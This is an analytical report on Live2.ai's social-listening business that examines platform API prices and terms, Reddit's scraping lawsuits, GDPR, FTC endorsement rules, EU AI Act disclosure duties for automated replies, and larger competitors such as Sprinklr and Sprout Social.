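Other companies' software usually gets a social network's posts through an API, an interface that the network can charge for or shut off. X used to sell access through two flat-rate plans, at $200 and $5,000, but has since replaced them with pay-per-use charges (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*).

X now charges half a US cent for each post a program reads, so the 1,000 launch-week posts about Chandni, the invented cosmetics brand, would cost $5 even if all of them were on X. Large brands cost far more to track. X caps pay-per-use at 3 million posts a month, which cost $15,000. The brand on Live2.ai's sample dashboard gets about 13 million mentions a month. If a quarter of them came from X, that brand alone would exceed the cap. Live2.ai's average customer pays about $1,400 a month, which would buy 280,000 posts if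 Live2.ai spent nothing on staff, servers or AI models.

Live2.ai probably can't rely on X's pay-per-use prices. In its developer agreement, X reserves the pay-per-use plan for hobbyists, prototypes and products with few users. Larger commercial products need an Enterprise plan, which isn't on the public price list. A brand can read its own mentions for a fifth of the normal price, but only through an app it owns, and the agreement forbids the brand to share the access keys.

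Replying can cost more than reading. X charges 1.5 cents to publish a post and 20 cents if the post contains a link. If Chandni's agent published 1,000 replies a week, they would cost $15 without links and $200 with a product link in each. A supplier that aims to turn conversations into sales would presumably want the links.

Other terms in the agreement could hurt Live2.ai more than the prices. X can end access immediately for any reason, and the developer must then delete every copy of the material. X limits its liability to $50. Using its posts for "surveillance or gathering intelligence", which includes tracking users or posts, requires X's written approval. Read literally, that covers much of what Live2.ai calls social intelligence, so a careful buyer would ask to see the approval. The agreement also bans showing X posts in an iframe, which displays one web page inside another. Suppliers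 often use iframes to put a social wall on a customer's site.

### YouTube relaxes a rule, Instagram tightens one

By default, YouTube forbids outside software from scraping its pages (copying them automatically instead of using the API) or keeping copies of videos without written approval. A supplier also has to delete or refresh most stored data after 30 days. It can show the number of likes, but it may not calculate new measures from YouTube's figures, such as a score based on likes and views. YouTube's own example of a banned measure is a "user engagement" figure that combines its data with other platforms'.

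These rules would have made much of Live2.ai's platform difficult to offer, but YouTube relaxed them this year. Since 1 June 2026, analytics companies that have passed an audit have been able to apply for an exception, according to YouTube's revision history. The exception lets them score creators, estimate sentiment from comments and keep the results for up to 36 months. They still have to delete or refresh the comments every 30 days. Chandni could therefore keep last winter's sentiment score, but staff could no longer see any comments behind it that customers have since deleted.

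Under the exception, an approved supplier can rate how safe a creator is for a brand before a campaign, but it can't certify afterwards that particular advertisements appeared beside safe videos. Live2.ai hasn't said whether it has passed the audit or applied.

YouTube's standard policies also restrict automatic replies. Software needs the account holder's express consent before it carries out an action, and it can't post automated comments without "prior specific and express consent". Chandni could switch on Autonomous Response and argue that this counts as consent to every reply, but YouTube might disagree, since nobody at Chandni would have seen the replies before they were posted.

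Instagram's owner, Meta, allows much of what Live2.ai wants to do, but it must first review the app and verify the business. Meta's *Instagram Public Content Access* lists permitted uses that include measuring public sentiment about a brand, providing customer support and obtaining rights to content.

An account can search for only 30 different hashtags in any seven days, according to Meta's *Hashtag Search*. That is enough to follow Chandni, its products and some rivals, but finding a new trend such as "one-tube face" is harder because the software can search only for specific tags. It would first have to find the new tag in posts that also carry one of the 30, or on another network.

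The same interface doesn't let software comment on posts it found by hashtag. Live2.ai usually asks for rights by posting a comment, so for those posts it needs another method, or a member of Chandni's staff has to write the comment by hand. Meta's *IG Media* adds that the interface returns only posts from professional accounts, so the software may be unable to retrieve an ordinary customer's beach photo even when anyone can see it in the app.

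On 30 July 2026, Meta's software stopped supplying the file for any video with licensed music, even to the account that posted it, according to Meta's *Instagram Platform*. It also withholds other people's reels, Instagram's short videos, if the owner has turned off downloads. If a creator agreed to let Chandni use her forty-second try-on but had set it to a pop song, Chandni would have to ask her for the file and might also need a licence for the song. A supplier of shoppable video can do very little about such a change except warn its customers.

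### Reddit goes to court

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, was open to selling access but wanted "clear terms" and only partners he considered collaborative, according to Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024). Reddit has since sued several businesses it accuses of taking posts without an agreement.

In one case, Reddit accused Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, of using bots to copy posts and train its models. Anthropic argued that this was really a copyright dispute, which would have kept it in federal court. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, reported that Judge Trina Thompson disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to a California state court. The five claims include breach of contract and interference with Reddit's servers. The order settles where the case will be heard, and Anthropic hasn't yet had to answer the accusations.

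In a copyright case, Live2.ai could argue that counting and classifying posts is fair use, an American defence for some unlicensed copying. Fair use isn't a defence to a claim that the company broke Reddit's user agreement, so Live2.ai wouldn't be protected just because it trained no AI models on the posts.

Buying the posts from a third party may be legally risky too. Reddit is also suing SerpApi, which collects and sells search results, and Perplexity, an AI search company. Reddit says they took its posts from Google's results, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026). Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reported that a Manhattan judge refused to dismiss most of the case on 31 July.

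Days earlier, *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (Masnick, 2026) had described a ruling in the other direction. A judge dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi, though Google can file it again. Both suits relied on a law against breaking through technical locks on copyrighted material. Masnick objects that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit, and that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts. These are serious objections, but a supplier that depends on brokers can't rely on them until higher courts settle the matter.

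Live2.ai may well have a licence for every network it lists. If it doesn't, a large customer's lawyers will probably find out before the customer signs a contract.

### Storing a post from Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects public posts that identify a person, because they are personal data. It would apply, for example, if Live2.ai's software stored a public post by a woman in Lyon saying that Chandni's sunscreen gave her a rash. The law also covers companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in it, so having an office in Bengaluru would not exempt Live2.ai.

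Chandni needs a legal ground for keeping the post. That ground is probably "legitimate interests", which requires it to weigh its reasons against the poster's interests and record the result. Finding out that a product causes rashes is a good reason to keep the post, but a profile of everything she has posted since 2019 is much harder to justify.

Information about her rash is also health data, which the GDPR generally forbids companies to process. One exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, and an open post to thousands of followers probably qualifies. X's stricter agreement bans profiling people by their health, so even if European law allowed Chandni to keep her post, it couldn't use posts from X to build a list of customers with sensitive skin.

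She has a right to be told who holds her data, normally within a month. A company can publish a notice instead if telling each person would take disproportionate effort, and most listening suppliers would presumably rely on that exception. If Chandni replies to her, it should tell her no later than in that reply. She can also object to the storage or ask Chandni to erase the post.

Most of these duties fall on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use the data. Chandni is the controller for posts about its own sunscreen. Live2.ai is then a "processor", which follows Chandni's instructions under a written contract and has its own duty to keep the data secure. But Live2.ai advertises one graph of creators, posts and audiences. If it gathers creators' profiles for its own purposes and offers them to many brands, it becomes a controller too and needs its own legal ground.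 Live2.ai says it keeps each customer's workspace separate, but that would help only if the profiles are separate too.

The planned European cloud solves only part of the problem, because European regulators treat it as a transfer abroad when an engineer in India opens a record stored in Frankfurt. As of the start of 2026, the European Commission had not recognised India's data laws as adequate, so such access generally needs approved contract clauses and a check of the legal risks. Brands therefore have reason to ask who can open the data as well as where Live2.ai stores it.

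### Reusing a customer's video in America

Next, Chandni puts a customer's video on its American website, with her permission. The customer received the sunscreen free and wrote "gifted" in her caption, but the social wall shows the video without the caption, so viewers don't see the disclosure.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, says in its Endorsement Guides advertisers must clearly disclose a connection to an endorser that viewers wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. A free product can be such a connection. Chandni is using the video to sell, so it needs a disclosure on its own page, whatever the customer wrote on Instagram. The safest place is probably in the video itself, where the software can't remove it.

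The brand has the main duty, but the Guides also warn that intermediaries may be liable for spreading endorsements they know or should know are deceptive. A supplier that only stores videos could plausibly say it had no way to know. That defence would be harder for Live2.ai, whose services, according to VCCircle, include audits and compliance checks on influencer and customer content.

The Guides explain how the FTC applies the general law against deception. A separate rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-written ones. It covers businesses that write or buy them, and businesses that publish testimonials about their own products when they should have known the testimonials were fake. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

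The same rule also applies to what a brand leaves out. Suppose Chandni's wall doubles as the site's review section and the software hides every review with negative sentiment. Chandni is breaking the rule if the page implies that it shows all or most reviews. Labelling the wall "our favourite customer videos" doesn't imply this. The filter could be the same in both cases, so whoever writes the heading has some legal responsibility that the dashboard may not mention.

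### Answering a complaint automatically

Autonomous Response takes less than a minute to answer the woman in Lyon who has the rash. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a system that deals directly with people to tell them they are interacting with AI, unless that is obvious. A reply from "Chandni Care" that says "so sorry to hear this, I'd be upset too" doesn't make it obvious that the sender is an AI.

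This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A July amendment postponed other parts of the Act but not this one. It also gave systems already on sale a few extra months to meet a related requirement to mark AI-written text so that other software can detect it.

The duty to tell people falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Here that is Live2.ai, which has to build the notice into the product. A company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own brand can also be the provider, so if Chandni ordered a custom agent and called it "Ask Chandni", it could be unclear which company had the duty. Either way, Chandni would be unwise to remove the notice, and it remains responsible for any claims about its sunscreen in the reply.

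It is less clear what happens if a member of staff approves the draft. The customer is arguably dealing with a person if she reads the complaint and rewrites the reply, but that argument is weak if she approves 200 drafts without reading them. Adding a short label to all of them would take little effort.

The postponement could also matter for emotion detection. The Act treats software that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a voice, as high-risk, and the amendment delayed the main duties for such systems until December 2027. This category probably includes detecting anger in a creator's voice, but not judging sentiment from written words. A brand that uses emotion detection software already has to inform the people it analyses. Live2.ai advertises models for sound but doesn't say whether they infer emotions.

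### Three larger suppliers

Live2.ai's competitors must follow the same laws but have far more money. Sprinklr, an American company, sells social listening, publishing, advertising and customer service software to large businesses. It reported revenue of $796 million for the year to January 2025, which equals Live2.ai's funding round every six or seven days. It says it has more than 1,900 business customers, and its AI agents answer customer-service questions.

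Sprout Social, also American, sells simpler software and says it has about 30,000 customers. Its agent, Trellis, answers staff's questions about social media data. Bazaarvoice, whose background is in shopping, collects reviews, distributes them to retailers' websites and uses AI to summarise them. In 2020 it bought Curalate, which makes shoppable photo galleries. Bazaarvoice is privately owned and does not publish its revenue.

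Prices are harder to establish because suppliers negotiate them. Xpoz (2026) puts Sprout's Professional plan at $299 per user a month and estimates that listening adds at least $999. On those figures, a team of five would pay about $30,000 a year. Toolradar, a software-comparison site, estimates that Sprinklr costs $60,000 to more than $200,000. Neither figure is a supplier's quote, and Xpoz sells a competing product, so it benefits if its competitors look expensive.

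| Supplier | Yearly income | Typical yearly price |
|---|---|---|
| Live2.ai | ARR of $4.1 million (June 2026) | $16,700 (average per brand) |
| Sprout Social | Revenue of $406 million (2024) | About $30,000 (five users, with listening) |
| Sprinklr | Revenue of $796 million (year to January 2025) | $60,000 to over $200,000 (estimate) |
| Bazaarvoice | Not published | Not published |

Live2.ai looks cheap because small shops lower the average amount its customers pay. A multinational that wanted listening, agents and social walls in ten countries would presumably pay much more.

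Larger suppliers can also spread the cost of data access over more customers. Suppose a network charged every supplier $500,000 a year for a commercial contract. That would be about $2,040 for each of Live2.ai's 245 brands, or 12 per cent of what the average brand pays, compared with about $17 for each of Sprout's 30,000 customers. Networks probably charge large users more, so the real gap should be smaller, but a minimum fee always hurts small suppliers most.

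### Why buy one product?

The argument for Live2.ai's combined product is clearest when something goes wrong. In the sunscreen example, one database connects the complaints about a shade to the videos that show it. A company using Sprinklr for listening and Bazaarvoice for the galleries would have to connect the two systems or have someone pass the information along by email. Using one supplier also means one security review and one contract, which large companies value more than outsiders might expect.

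But a customer benefits only if it uses both halves of the product. A brand that sells mainly through supermarkets has little need for shoppable video, and a small online shop may not have enough mentions to need a crisis agent. Live2.ai hasn't said how many customers pay for both. That number would be better evidence for its strategy than the total number of brands.

The larger suppliers can also buy or build the half they lack. Shoppable video is an established product with several suppliers on Shopify alone, and Bazaarvoice bought a company that made galleries. An acquired product often stays separate for years because the two databases describe customers and products differently, and Live2.ai has an advantage for as long as that separation lasts. A large supplier might also decide that buying Live2.ai is the quickest solution, which would suit IvyCap if the price was high enough.

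General AI models threaten Live2.ai's analysis more than the rest of its product. A brand can already give its posts to a leading model, ask why complaints rose and get a good answer. Chandni's $5 worth of posts from X would need only a small program and someone to maintain it. That makes a summary of complaints hard to sell for $1,400 a month.

The most defensible things Live2.ai sells are probably the routine ones that the model alone doesn't provide: access to Instagram, a record of each creator's permission, an up-to-date product catalogue and someone to call when a wrong reply goes out. They also depend on the networks' terms, which can limit how unified the product can be. If YouTube doesn't allow its engagement figures in a combined total, the dashboard has to show them separately, however good the underlying graph is.

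Better models help Live2.ai too, since it can rent them and its software should make fewer mistakes. But its rivals get the same improvement at about the same time. Reliable data contracts and a few large customers willing to describe their results would probably help the planned expansion more than a ninth agent would.

### Since the announcement

Live2.ai appears to have announced no acquisition, major product or large new customer between 27 October and early December 2026. Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Perplexity was still at an early stage in November, with the two sides arguing over lawyers. Perplexity gave up its attempt to use Proskauer Rose, which had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.
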